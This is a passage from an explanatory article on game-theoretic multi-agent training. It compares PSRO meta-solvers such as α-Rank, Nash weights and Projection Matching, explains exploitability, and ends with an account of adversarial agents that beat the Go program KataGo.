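| **X** | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

X beats each of the others by a small margin, so α-Rank gives it a score of 1 in the full game. The others beat each other in cycles, some by a large margin. Suppose the population starts with only C and the third step always finds the exact best response.

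1. All the weight is on C. D earns the most against it (10), so the program adds D.
2. D beats C, so α-Rank puts all the weight on D. A earns the most against D (10), so the program adds A.
3. A beats both C and D and takes all the weight. B earns the most against A (10), so the program adds B.
4. The population is now A, B, C and D, and none of them beats all the others.

The weights at the fourth step come from the same kind of equations as in the example with the cloned Rock. The crowd leaves each agent for any agent that beats it. B beats A, C beats B, A and D beat C, and A and B beat D. If a, b, c and d are the shares of time the crowd spends on each agent, departures and arrivals balance when

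- A: a = c + d
- B: b = a + d
- C: 2c = b
- D: 2d = c

The last two equations give c = 2d and b = 4d, and the first then gives a = 3d. The shares add up to 1, so A has a weight of 0.3, B 0.4, C 0.2 and D 0.1.

Muller and colleagues give different weights, 1/3 each for A and B and 1/6 each for C and D. These can't be right, because they break the second equation. The crowd would arrive at B from A and D at a rate of 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2 but leave it at a rate of only 1/3. The mistake doesn't change the result, as the average payoffs against each mixture show.

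| possible new agent | with the printed weights | with the recomputed weights |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | −1.5 | −2.8 |
| **B** | −13.2 | −16.9 |
| **C** | 31.3 | 38.7 |
| **D** | −2.0 | −1.4 |
| **X** | 0.1 | 0.1 |

C is the best response either way because it earns 100 whenever it meets B. But C is already in the population, so the loop stops without adding X. Muller and colleagues show that the same happens when each player has a separate population.

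The paper specifies that φ is much larger than 1, but with ε at 0.1 and the recomputed weights, the loop misses X for any φ above 1. Even when φ is just above 1, B earns about 0.2 against the mixture, which is more than X earns.

Double oracle would find X in this game. Its first three steps are the same. The equilibrium of A, B, C and D then gives about 90% of the weight to A, 9% to C, 1% to B and none to D. None of the four earns a positive payoff against that mixture, so X, which earns 0.1, is the best response.

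α-Rank's weights aren't an equilibrium. C can earn 38.7 against a mixture that already includes C, so the program can return C again instead of finding anything new. *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers* (Marris, Muller and colleagues, 2021) points out that with equilibrium weights, any response that gains is guaranteed to be new.

### Counting opponents beaten

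Muller and colleagues kept α-Rank and changed the third step. α-Rank with a large α depends only on who beats whom, while an ordinary best response also depends on by how much. They therefore defined a preference-based best response, which ignores the margin. For a game with one population, it is the agent with the highest value of

the total weight of the opponents that it beats

At the fourth step, this score is 0.3 for A, which beats C and D; 0.4 for B, which beats A and D; 0.4 for C, which beats only B; 0.2 for D, which beats only C; and 1 for X. X therefore joins the population, and at the next step α-Rank gives it all the weight. With the printed weights, the scores for A, B, C and D are 1/3, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, but X still scores 1.

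The score matches how α-Rank works, because the evolving population switches more often to an agent that beats opponents with more total weight. Training for a high score therefore produces the kind of agent that α-Rank is likely to rank highly next.

The program might well find X sooner. Against C alone, A, D and X all score 1 because each beats C, and the definition has no rule for breaking the tie. Muller and colleagues follow the sequence in which X is passed over in every tie. Even then, X is the only possible choice at the fourth step.

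With separate populations, a player's score for a new agent is the total weight of the combinations in which that player would do better by switching to it. In this setting, the table can contain several sink components. The program finds a response for each one separately, so it may add several new agents for a player in one round.

### What Muller and colleagues proved

They call PSRO with α-Rank and this new response α-PSRO. Their theorems concern whether the final population contains the sink component of the full game, meaning the strategies that would survive if every possible strategy were available. Convergence is full if the population contains the whole component, and partial if it contains at least one cycle within the component (or the single strategy, if the component has only one).

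For a single population, α-PSRO always converges at least partially. A strategy in the sink component beats every strategy outside it, so if the population has no member of the component, any member would score 1. No agent already in the population can score 1. An agent with some weight doesn't beat itself, and an agent with no weight would have to beat every agent that has weight, in which case α-Rank would have given it weight too. α-PSRO therefore can't stop before it has added a member of the component.

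Partial convergence can leave strategies out. In the same game without X, A, B, C and D make up the sink component. Starting from C, the program may add A and then B. These three form a cycle, so each has a weight of 1/3. Each beats one of the other two and so scores 1/3. D also scores 1/3, because it beats C. If the program breaks the tie by choosing an agent it already has, it stops without adding D.

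A novelty condition prevents this by letting the program choose only strategies that are not already in the population and have a score above zero. In the example, D is the only such strategy. With this condition, α-PSRO converges fully to at least one sink component, whether there is one population or several.

The novelty condition matters more with several populations, because without it α-PSRO can miss every sink component. Muller and colleagues give an example with three players who have three strategies each. To reach the best combination, the first player must switch to strategy 3, and then the third player must do the same. The first switch brings only a small benefit, and strategy 2, which the first player already has, scores higher. α-PSRO therefore keeps choosing strategy 2 and stops before the first switch, after which the third player could have reached the best combination.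 If the population reaches any member of a sink component, however, it will converge at least partially to that component, even without the novelty condition.

The sink component is useful to find in symmetric two-player zero-sum games, where both players have the same options, because at least one Nash equilibrium uses only strategies from it. If every win is worth the same amount, all the equilibria do. A population that contains the whole component therefore contains every strategy needed for an equilibrium that no opponent can exploit. The developer would still have to compute that equilibrium, because α-Rank's weights can be very easy to exploit, as the 38.7 for C shows.

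The sink component can also contain unnecessary strategies. In another example from Muller and colleagues, two strategies are enough to guarantee the first player an average payoff of zero, and a third earns slightly less against the opponent's equilibrium mixture. All three are in the sink component, but double oracle never adds the third. They count this as a failure to converge to α-Rank, though a developer who only wanted an agent that is hard to beat would lose nothing by leaving that strategy out.

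### When ordinary reinforcement learning is enough

In a small game, a program can check every strategy and count the opponents each one beats. In a large game, it has to train a neural network, and reinforcement learning normally maximises average reward. Muller and colleagues identify two kinds of single-population game in which maximising average reward also gives a preference-based best response.

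In the first, one agent's expected payoff against another is always 1 or 0, so one of them wins every time. An agent's average payoff therefore equals the weight of the opponents it beats. In the second, every agent has a strength, and the payoff depends only on the difference between the two agents' strengths. The agent with the highest average payoff therefore also beats as many opponents as possible. But games of this second kind have no cycles, so a developer would hardly need α-Rank for them.

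Rewarding an agent only for winning removes the effect of margins if the same agent wins every time two agents meet, but not if luck matters. Suppose two opponents have equal weight. Agent A wins 51% of its games against each of them, while agent B wins all its games against one and 40% against the other. Reinforcement learning would favor B, which wins 70% of its games overall, but the preference-based score is 1 for A and 0.5 for B.

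No reward for single games can fix this, because one game isn't enough to tell whether an agent beats an opponent on average. In poker, and in any game between agents that choose some of their moves at random, standard training therefore produces a different response from the one the theorems require. Muller and colleagues suggested future work on preference-based reinforcement learning, a family of methods that learn from comparisons.

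### Random games

They first compared the two kinds of response in games small enough for exact calculation. Each game's payoffs were the sum of two randomly generated parts, one reflecting each strategy's general strength and the other creating cycles. The games had two to five players with up to 30 strategies each, and the largest had more than 24 million combinations of strategies. They generated a million games of each size and ran both versions ten times on each game, starting from a random strategy.

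One measure was the share of the combinations favoured by α-Rank at the end of training that belonged to a sink component of the full game. This share was nearly always above 95% or below 5%, so a run either found a component or missed it. The preference-based response found sink components more often than the ordinary response at every size, even though it can fail in the worst case when there are several populations.

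This supports the theory, but only by α-Rank's own criterion. The test shows that a response designed to find sink components finds more of them, but not that the resulting agents are harder to exploit.

### Poker

The poker experiments used a different standard, NashConv, which is the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best response. It is zero at a Nash equilibrium, and for two players it measures exploitability. This was a harder test for α-Rank, which doesn't try to minimise NashConv.

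These experiments also used the ordinary best response rather than the preference-based one, so none of the convergence theorems applies to them. Nothing ruled out the kind of failure seen in the five-strategy game.

In two-player Kuhn poker, α-Rank reduced NashConv towards zero about as fast as exact Nash weights did. It was also competitive with exact Nash in two-player Leduc poker. Weighting all opponents equally was slower in Kuhn, which Muller and colleagues attributed to time spent learning to beat bad agents.

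The fourth method was projected replicator dynamics, which Lanctot and colleagues had introduced with PSRO. They worried that an agent trained only against an equilibrium would never practise against the agents outside it. Their method simulates an evolving population but guarantees every agent a minimum weight. With ten agents and the setting that worked best in their Leduc experiments, that minimum would be 4%. In two-player Kuhn, the method performed about as well as exact Nash and α-Rank. However, Muller and colleagues set the minimum so close to zero that it had practically no effect. Their comparison therefore tests the method as a way to approximate an equilibrium and provides little evidence about the value of practising against weaker agents.

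For games with three to five players, the researchers had no exact Nash weights to compare with. In Kuhn poker, α-Rank and projected replicator dynamics improved at similar rates. In three-player Leduc, α-Rank improved fastest and equal weights came second for most of training, but projected replicator dynamics eventually reached a similar level to both.

The Leduc result is the paper's best evidence for α-Rank because it comes from the kind of game α-Rank was supposed to help with, but it is only one game. Unlike α-Rank, the replicator method relies on a simulation that has to be tuned. Its results depend on how long the simulation runs, and its dynamics can be chaotic, so it might have done better with a different setting.

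In all of these runs, the program found exact best responses by searching the whole game, which isn't feasible in large games. The results therefore show how good the weights were when the training step was perfect. The payoff tables were estimated from only 100 simulated games per entry, about a tenth of what Rowland and colleagues had needed for reasonably accurate α-Rank scores. α-Rank still did well, which suggests that weights for choosing opponents don't need to be as accurate as a published ranking.

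### Why Rectified Nash stalls

Rectified Nash performed worst in two-player Kuhn poker, where its NashConv barely changed. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) had introduced the method to make populations more diverse. For each agent in the equilibrium, it trains a successor against only the equilibrium opponents that the agent already beats or ties with. This is meant to build on the agent's strengths instead of repairing its weaknesses.

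The paper measures diversity by multiplying the winner's margin by both agents' equilibrium weights for each pair of agents, then adding up the results. Rock, Paper and Scissors have a diversity of 3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/3. If one agent beats all the others, it gets all the weight, so the diversity is zero.

Muller and colleagues traced what went wrong in Kuhn poker, where the first and second players have different roles:

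1. Each player starts with a random agent and trains a best response to the other's. The second player's new agent beats both of the first player's agents.
2. The first player may train only against agents that it beats. That leaves the second player's random agent, so it trains the same response again. The second player trains one more new agent, which also beats everything the first player has.
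3. The first player still has only the random agent to train against. It has nothing new to offer, so the second player starts repeating itself too.

From then on, the program kept adding agents that showed no new behaviour. It ended with only five different agents, two for the first player and three for the second. The first player's trained agent earned 0.49 per game against the random opponent but lost 0.18 per game against the second player's first trained agent, and the rule kept it from training against that agent.

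Muller and colleagues point out that Rectified Nash was designed for symmetric games, and Kuhn poker isn't symmetric. But McAleer, Fox and colleagues (2020) found in *Pipeline PSRO* that it also fails in a symmetric game, so asymmetry can't be the whole explanation. Their game is rock-paper-scissors with a fourth strategy that beats each of the others by 0.4, while a win among the original three is worth 1.

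Starting from Rock, the program adds Paper and then Scissors, and the three share the weight equally. Rock's successor then trains against an equal mixture of Rock and Scissors. Rock earns 0.5 against that mixture and the fourth strategy earns 0.4, so the best response is Rock. Training successors to Paper and Scissors likewise produces Paper and Scissors again, so the program stops. Against the full mixture, Rock would have earned 0 and the fourth strategy 0.4, so double oracle would have found the fourth strategy immediately.

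This is close to what happens to α-Rank in the five-strategy game. In both cases, an existing agent earns more against the training mixture than a strategy that beats every other strategy, so the program wrongly treats training as complete. McAleer and colleagues also tested Rectified Nash on random symmetric games with 60 strategies, where it rarely got close to an equilibrium, and on Leduc poker, where it never reached low exploitability.

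When Muller and colleagues estimated each payoff from only about ten games, a few runs of Rectified Nash did reach low exploitability, perhaps because noise in the estimates pushed the program out of its loop.

### Simulated football

The only test with large neural networks used the football simulator from *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*. Muller and colleagues trained 32 agents at a time and formed each team from copies of a single agent. The agents trained half the time against each other and half against opponents drawn from the PSRO population. After every billion training steps, the three best agents joined the population.

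In three-a-side games, the researchers trained one set of agents with α-Rank weights and another with equal weights, then played the best eight from each set against each other. The α-Rank agents clearly did better. But the researchers also used α-Rank to decide which agents joined the first population and Nash averaging for the second, so either difference could have produced the gap.

A second test, with two-a-side teams, compared α-Rank with training in which the agents only played each other. Neither test included Nash weights, the standard choice, so the tests can't show whether α-Rank is better than Nash weights. Muller and colleagues called the football results preliminary and said firm conclusions would need more experiments, including some that change one part of the method at a time.

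### What remains unproved for large neural agents

The convergence theorems assume that the program can search every strategy in the game and recognise when no strategies are left to add. *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (2026) describes exact best responses as rarely tractable in practice. A neural network that fails to improve may have missed a better strategy, and any gain it finds is only a lower bound on what a stronger opponent could achieve. Bighashdel and colleagues mention a more modest name for the result, a resource-bounded Nash equilibrium, which means that no one has found a better strategy with the computing power available.

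This affects all versions of PSRO, including those with Nash weights. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) notes that the usual measure of progress can be computed exactly only in small discrete games, and must be estimated with trained agents in other games. Comparisons of meta-solvers therefore tend to use small games. In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) used exact best responses and exact payoffs so that training errors wouldn't obscure differences between the solvers.

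α-PSRO has a further problem with its novelty condition. In a game with a short list of strategies, it is easy to tell whether one is new. A neural network becomes a slightly different agent if a single one of its weights changes, so a program could satisfy the condition forever by adding near-copies. These would make the payoff table larger without making the population better, and they would distort α-Rank's weights in the same way as the cloned Rock. A workable version would need a rule for how different a new agent has to be, and the theorems don't provide one.

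Nash weights have a longer record in large games than α-Rank. McAleer and colleagues used them to train neural networks for Barrage Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces and about 10⁵⁰ possible lines of play. Their version of PSRO trains several agents at once, so the later ones have already started learning when the earlier ones finish. It won an average of 71% of its games against existing programs. However, Stratego is a two-player zero-sum game, so it lacks the features that made Nash weights impractical and α-Rank attractive.

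## Does the best method for evaluation also train the best agents?

PSRO needs weights over its agents both during training and when developers test or release the finished population. During training, the weights determine how often the next agent plays against each existing one. Afterwards, they determine how often each agent in the population plays. Most versions of PSRO use the same weights at both stages, though the stages have different aims.

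### Weights for training and weights for play

Suppose the population consists of Rock, Paper, Scissors and Dud, an agent that loses to the other three. A win is worth +1 and a loss −1. The equilibrium gives Rock, Paper and Scissors a weight of 1/3 each and Dud none, and no opponent can gain against that mixture. If all four agents had equal weights, an opponent who always played Rock would gain 0.25 per game. With seven Duds instead of one, still equally weighted, the gain would rise to 0.7, even though the population would still contain the unbeatable mixture.

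Weights for play should therefore leave Dud out, but weights for training may need to include it. If Dud has no weight, the next agent gets no reward for beating it, and a neural network may forget how to do so. PSRO can correct this later, because Dud stays in the payoff table and can regain weight if new agents start losing to it. But this takes at least one more round of training.

Beaten agents are sometimes useful for play as well. If the population has only Rock and Paper, the equilibrium puts all the weight on Paper, so Scissors would win every game against it. Equal weights would limit any opponent to an average of 0.5 per game, and a mixture of one third Rock and two thirds Paper would limit any opponent to 1/3. An equilibrium protects only against agents in its payoff table, and this table doesn't include Scissors yet.

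Marris and colleagues warned that training weights may be unsuitable for judging a population, because some meta-solvers choose them at random or spread them widely on purpose. They therefore measured each population twice, once with its own training weights and once with the equilibrium that gave the players the highest total payoff.

### A solver discovered by a language model

In February 2026, Li and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to design both sets of weights. In AlphaEvolve, a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score well. One program set the weights for training and another set those for measuring exploitability. Both started by giving every agent the same weight. AlphaEvolve scored each pair of programs by how exploitable the final mixture was in four small games: two kinds of poker, the bidding game Goofspiel and Liar's Dice.

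The researchers named the result Smoothed Hybrid Optimistic Regret, or SHOR. Both of its programs simulate players who start with equal weights and adjust them over thousands of steps. At each step, a program does the following for each player:

1. It works out each agent's average payoff against the other players' current weights.
2. It subtracts the average over all the player's agents, so that above-average agents have positive scores.
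3. It adds each score to the agent's running total and raises any negative total to zero.
4. It sets the weights in proportion to the totals.

The method is "optimistic" because it gives extra emphasis to the latest change in payoffs, as if that change will continue. The training program also adds a small bonus for agents with little weight. It blends in a second set of weights that favours whichever agent currently has the highest payoff, and reduces the second set's share from 30% to 5% over the first 75 rounds of PSRO. Its final weights are averages over all the steps. The evaluation program has no bonus and almost no blending, and it uses only the weights from the last step.

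This division of labour looks sensible, with more variety in training and more precision in evaluation. Li and colleagues tested it by using each program for both training and evaluation. The table compares the resulting exploitability with that of the original pair, on the four games used in the search and on 14 others. Each figure uses the middle half of the results, which limits the influence of unusual games.

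| weights used for both jobs | four search games | 14 other games |
|---|---|---|
| **SHOR's training program** | 40% lower | 5% lower |
| **SHOR's evaluation program** | 3.8 times as high | 3.5 times as high |
| **Projection Matching** | 9% higher | 13% lower |

Using separate solvers for training and evaluation brought no benefit. The solver designed for training was slightly better at evaluation than the one designed for evaluation, and much better at training.

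The lack of variety probably doesn't explain why the evaluation program trained so badly. When the researchers removed the bonus, the blending or the gradual schedule from the original pair, one at a time, exploitability on the 14 other games fell by 3% to 5%. The most likely cause is the use of the last step's weights. In a cycle, the simulated players can keep switching from Rock to Paper to Scissors, so the last step may fall almost anywhere in the cycle, while the average over many steps settles closer to the equilibrium.

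Projection Matching, the third method in the table, is a simplified solver that Li and colleagues made by hand from SHOR. It drops the optimism, the bonus and the blending, and does both jobs with the same averaged weights. If u(i) is agent i's average payoff against the current weights and ū is the average of these payoffs over the player's agents, each step updates a running total R(i):

R(i) ← R(i) + u(i) − ū

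The agent's new weight is its total divided by the sum of all the positive totals, or zero if its total is negative. With k agents per player, the program runs for 1,000 + 20(k − 1) steps. In the population with one Dud, when all four agents have equal weight, Rock, Paper and Scissors each score 0.25 and Dud scores −0.75. The average is zero, so Dud loses all its weight at the first step and the other three split the weight equally. A solver can therefore train well in these games while ignoring thoroughly beaten agents.

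The comparison covered equal weights, α-Rank, projected replicator dynamics, ordinary regret matching and, in two-player games, exact Nash weights. SHOR and Projection Matching were among the three best methods in all 18 games, and had the lowest exploitability in 12. They also beat the other methods on random zero-sum games with three to five players. The older methods, including α-Rank, usually stopped improving before the halfway point, while the new ones kept improving. These results count against the hope that α-Rank would be the natural choice for games with many players, at least if the goal is low exploitability.

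Li and colleagues left two-player games out of the random test because exact Nash weights would have won easily. They also acknowledged that AlphaEvolve ran only once, that most of the 14 other games came from the same families as the search games, and that neither solver has a proof of convergence.

A more important limit for the question of forgetting is that every new agent was an exact best response, calculated without any gradual learning that could be forgotten. The experiment shows that one solver can work for both evaluation and training when training is perfect, but not whether a neural network needs to practice against opponents it has already beaten.

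### When a language model writes the agents

*Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a case where training is far from perfect. It replaces the neural network in PSRO with a language model that writes each new agent as a Python program. The model's prompt contains the rules of the game and either the source code or a description of existing agents. The new program then plays against the equilibrium mixture. In one version, called linear refinement, the model can revise a losing program up to ten times.

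The main test was rock-paper-scissors with 1,000 throws per match, which gives an agent time to find patterns in its opponent's play. After 20 rounds of PSRO, the final mixture played against 43 hand-written programs from past competitions. The table shows the results for linear refinement with source code in the prompt. Winnings are in points per match, and the overall score is the average winnings minus the largest loss.

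| opponents shown to the model | average winnings | largest loss | overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The five with the highest weights** | 159.8 | 37.7 | 122.1 |
| **All those with any weight** | 167.7 | 83.2 | 84.5 |
| **Only those above a minimum weight** | 57.3 | 183.2 | −125.8 |

Hennes and colleagues suggested that the equilibrium often puts most of its weight on the latest counter-strategy. The minimum-weight rule would then leave only one opponent in the prompt, and the model would write a program that beats that opponent but is brittle against others. Always showing five opponents would encourage a more general program.

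They offered this as a plausible explanation but didn't test it. The rule mattered much less in the other three versions of the experiment. Showing five opponents was better in two of them and worse in one, but all three differences were well within the margin of error. The experiment changed only the prompt, and the system still scored new programs against equilibrium weights, so the result suggests that a language model benefits from seeing opponents with little weight, but not that training should give those opponents more weight. Showing the model no opponents was much worse, and the largest loss was 614 points, when the model had a single attempt.

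A more thorough search for the best response didn't improve every measure. When AlphaEvolve wrote the agents, the largest loss was only 25.2 points, though this varied a lot between runs, and average winnings fell to 50.5. Hennes and colleagues attributed the lower winnings to the equilibrium, which gives weak opponents less and less weight, so new agents gain little by learning to exploit them. This is a drawback of equilibrium weights for a developer whose agent will meet many weak opponents.

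In 100-hand matches of Leduc poker, a better search helped on both counts. The next table shows average results against an almost perfect equilibrium player, a player that always calls, and a player that folds whenever possible.

| how PSRO made new agents | average winnings | largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| **Language model, one attempt** | 40.4 | 19.6 |
| **Language model, linear refinement** | 43.8 | 9.8 |
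| **Language model with AlphaEvolve** | 49.3 | 4.4 |
| **Neural network** | 13.3 | 58.4 |

The largest losses came against the equilibrium player. All four versions trained against equilibrium mixtures, so the differences come from how well each one found a response. In large games, improving the training step may matter more than improving the weights. However, three opponents can't reveal every weakness, so the true exploitability could be higher than the largest loss.

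Hennes and colleagues also describe earlier combinations of PSRO and language models. In LLM-PSRO (2025), a model writes several programs and the system keeps the best, without revising any. A 2024 system uses equilibrium methods to choose instructions for a model that negotiates or debates. In both, as in Hennes and colleagues' own system, the equilibrium shapes a program or a prompt, and the language model stays the same. These results therefore don't show whether equilibrium weights would help train the model, as Elo did in *Elo-Evolve*.

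### Equilibria that need a coordinator

In games where players can gain by working together, the form of the equilibrium may matter more than how widely it spreads the weights. Marris and colleagues illustrate this with two drivers at a junction, who can each go or wait. In one Nash equilibrium, each driver goes with probability 1/11. They both wait 83% of the time and still occasionally crash. Tossing a coin to decide who goes would be better, but drivers who choose independently can't do that.

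A traffic light solves the problem by making drivers' choices depend on a shared signal. In a correlated equilibrium, a trusted coordinator draws a combination of strategies at random and privately tells each player which strategy to use. No player can gain by disobeying if the others obey. A coarse correlated equilibrium only requires that no player can gain by deciding to ignore the coordinator before hearing the recommendation.

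Correlated equilibria are much easier to compute than Nash equilibria in games with many players, because the conditions are linear in the probabilities of the combinations. There are usually many of them, so Marris and colleagues choose the one with the highest Gini impurity:

1 − (sum of the squared probabilities of all the combinations)

Like entropy, this measure is highest when the probabilities are as even as possible. Exactly one correlated equilibrium maximises it, and quadratic programming, a standard optimisation method, can find that equilibrium.

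The training loop, Joint PSRO, adds agents that respond to the coordinator's whole distribution. Each round, a player gets one new agent with coarse correlated equilibria, or one for each recommendation it might receive with ordinary correlated equilibria. Marris and colleagues proved that the loop reaches an equilibrium of the full game if training is exact, although this can take exponentially long in the worst case.

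They tested it on small games with exact training. In three-player Kuhn poker, several solvers converged, so the correlated ones had no advantage. The correlated solvers had a large advantage in Trade Comm, where two players who share a payoff must learn to signal which items they want to trade. All the exact coarse solvers found the highest possible total payoff, while equal weights, α-Rank and projected replicator dynamics did not. The loop also found the highest possible total payoff in Sheriff, a bargaining game between a smuggler and an official.

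More variety in training helped in these games. Solvers that always chose an equilibrium with the highest total payoff could get stuck unless they picked randomly among equally good ones. But variety alone wasn't enough. Random equilibria did much better than random weights, and equilibria with evenly spread weights did better than equal weights for all agents. These gains also depend on a coordinator during play, and a company that releases one agent to play against strangers can't assume that they will all receive the same signal.

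### Changing the weights during training

*Self-adaptive PSRO* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) tests whether the best weights change as the population grows. On a random two-player zero-sum game with 200 strategies per player, equal weights had the lowest exploitability at first, and then α-Rank did. Eventually both α-Rank and projected replicator dynamics had lower exploitability than equal weights, which stopped improving.

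The two small populations above show how this can happen. Equal weights are less exploitable than the equilibrium when the population has only Rock and Paper, but more exploitable once it has accumulated several Duds. *Self-adaptive PSRO* scored each method with its own training weights, so the late result doesn't show that equal weights produced a worse population. They may have produced good agents but been a bad way to weight them for evaluation. A footnote in the paper acknowledges that other researchers treat exploration and evaluation as separate problems, and that a developer could use a different solver for each.

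The team's system instead combines the three solvers in proportions that can change every round. A neural network sets the proportions based on the results so far. It also sets how long to train each new agent and how much of the previous one to copy as a starting point. On all five sizes of random game, the combination ended with lower exploitability than any single solver. Among five larger games, it did so in a negotiation game and tic-tac-toe but not in Leduc poker, Goofspiel or Liar's Dice.

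In the 200-strategy game, the network kept each solver's share near one third throughout, so a fixed blend might work almost as well. Such a blend always gives some weight to beaten agents, and with ten agents, the equal-weights third alone gives each at least about 3%. The comparison didn't include exact Nash weights, the obvious choice for two-player zero-sum games of this size, so it doesn't show that blending is better than computing an equilibrium.

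### Keeping skills instead of opponents

A trainer can also prevent forgetting by changing what agents remember. *NeuPL* (Liu, Marris and colleagues, 2022) used one neural network for the whole population. The network receives a description of the opponents an agent should train against, and behaves differently for each description. All the agents keep improving together, so a poorly trained early agent doesn't stay that way. The agents also share skills such as moving around or remembering what an opponent did.

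The main test was a video-game version of rock-paper-scissors, in which players see only the area in front of them and collect items before a confrontation. A NeuPL population of up to eight agents beat eight-agent populations trained with four versions of ordinary PSRO, including versions with twice as much training. Both methods used Nash weights, so the advantage came from how the agents learned.

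Liu and colleagues also tested the value of shared skills directly by training new agents against fixed mixtures of NeuPL's first two, four or seven agents. An agent that started from scratch learned to beat the first mixture but failed against the other two despite long training. Agents that inherited NeuPL's perception and memory succeeded against all three. Giving beaten opponents more weight might not have helped the agent that started from scratch, because it lacked skills it needed against every opponent.

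NeuPL also adapted to simulated two-a-side football, where newer agents usually beat older ones. The Nash weights mostly fell on each agent's immediate predecessor, so training came close to simple self-play. A developer therefore doesn't need to know in advance whether a game has important cycles. However, Liu and colleagues' paper covers only symmetric zero-sum games and leaves other kinds to future work.

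### When equal weights are a good choice

For two-player zero-sum games with a payoff table of manageable size, the evidence favours Nash weights. They have double oracle's guarantee when training is exact. Projection Matching has the best results in competitive games with more players, though only in games small enough for exact training. In games that reward coordination, correlated equilibria are better if the players will have a coordinator. α-Rank wasn't the best choice for any of these groups of games in the more recent comparisons.

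Equal weights have practical advantages that exploitability curves don't show. They don't depend on payoffs, so developers can train without filling in a payoff table, which avoids a lot of work in games with many players. Errors in estimated win rates can't affect them, and every old opponent stays in training. In two-player zero-sum games, they also have the convergence guarantee of fictitious play.

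Their early lead in random games could matter when each round takes a lot of computing time. In *Boosting Studies of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning on Google Research Football Environment*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2023) needed about 12 hours on a large server to train one 11-a-side team against a fixed opponent. The resulting teams had learned to exploit that opponent's particular weaknesses, so they needed to train against more varied opponents. A developer who can run only a few such rounds will care less about which method wins after a hundred.

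The main disadvantage of equal weights is that they include every Dud when the population plays. Developers can avoid this by training with equal weights and computing an equilibrium mixture of the agents at the end. They would still have to run the matches for a payoff table, but only among the agents they might release. Comparing that mixture with one from a population trained on Nash weights would show whether equal weights produce worse agents or only a worse mixture of them.

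## What does a ranking miss about opponents that were not tested?

Elo, Nash averaging and α-Rank all start from a payoff table, so they rank agents only by their results against the other agents in it. In the earlier population of Rock and Paper, all three methods put Paper first, even though Scissors, which was not tested, would beat it. Nash averaging and α-Rank handle cycles better than Elo does, but they can't show how an agent would do against an untested opponent either.

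A good score against an equilibrium mixture of opponents can also miss an opponent that would easily beat the player. *Mastering Multi-Drone Volleyball through Hierarchical Co-Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) trained simulated drones to play volleyball. The final team won 71.5% of its games against the team from the previous stage of training. Because a cycle could make that figure misleading, Zhang and colleagues also picked ten teams at random from their own and rival methods, computed the equilibrium mixture and tested both teams against it. The final team won 47.6% of those games, and the team from the previous stage won 31.4%. Zhang and colleagues took a result close to 50% as a sign that the final team was near the equilibrium of the ten. But a player who always throws Rock also breaks even against an equal mixture of Rock, Paper and Scissors, even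 though an opponent who always throws Paper would win every game.

### Exploitability

Exploitability measures how badly an agent does against the worst possible opponent, whether or not that opponent is in the table. In a two-player zero-sum game, perfect play guarantees each player a certain average payoff, known as the value of the game. An agent's exploitability is

value of the game − the agent's average payoff against a best response

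If the two players have different roles, exploitability is averaged over both roles. In rock-paper-scissors, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the value of the game is 0. Always throwing Rock has an exploitability of 1 because Paper beats it every time, while choosing uniformly at random has an exploitability of 0.

An agent can do well in a tournament and still lose heavily to an opponent that exploits its weaknesses. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2016) examined several poker programs, including those that came second and third in that year's main computer competition. Against the opponent best able to exploit it, each program would lose more than a player who folds every hand. Always folding loses the compulsory bets, an average of 0.75 big blinds per hand, while the programs that simplified the game by grouping similar hands would lose more than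 3.

Computing exploitability exactly means checking every possible line of play. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) describes this as barely feasible for two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes, which has about 10¹⁴ decision points, and hopeless for Go, which has about 10¹⁷⁰. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) computes exact exploitability for five large games and compares agents from more than 7,000 training runs. Methods based on fictitious play and double oracle did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning. Those methods' convergence guarantees don't cover the imperfect best responses that neural networks learn.

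In larger games, researchers freeze the agent and train another, called an exploiter, to beat it, much as PSRO trains each new agent. This gives a lower bound on exploitability. An exploiter that wins 90% of its games proves the agent has a serious weakness, but one that keeps losing may just be a poor exploiter.

Timbers and colleagues tried their exploiter on simple poker players whose exploitability they could calculate. It found 99% of the exploitability of a player who acts at random, but only 69% for a player who always calls. An older method with built-in poker knowledge found 65% for the random player and 99% for the caller. It therefore makes sense to train several exploiters and keep the best result. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) uses three, each with a different method. *NashDreamer* (2026) uses ten from different random starts, and flags any exploiter that does worse against the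 agent than a copy of the agent would, because that exploiter needed more training.

Exploitability doesn't measure how hard a weakness is to find. As Timbers and colleagues point out, a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play is as exploitable as a program that always resigns, since the best opponent beats both every time. They suggest also measuring how much training an exploiter needs.

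### How a novice-level agent beat KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained agents to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The agents played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo. They could query its neural network for its likely moves but could not access the network's weights.

The first exploiter got KataGo to end games too early, and a simple rule against early passing stopped it completely. The researchers then trained a second exploiter against the protected version. It learned to get KataGo to build a ring of stones that KataGo wrongly treated as safe, and then to capture the whole ring. The table shows the second exploiter's results against ordinary KataGo, which plays better when it searches more before each move.

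| KataGo's search steps per move | games | exploiter's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 1,000 | 100% |
| **4,096** | 1,000 | 97% |
| **1 million** | 50 | 82% |
| **10 million** | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that with 4,096 steps KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Training the exploiter took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

The exploiter was nevertheless a poor Go player. It played more than 2,300 games on a public server and reached a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. A novice on the research team also beat it, even though the exploiter beats KataGo and KataGo would easily beat the novice.

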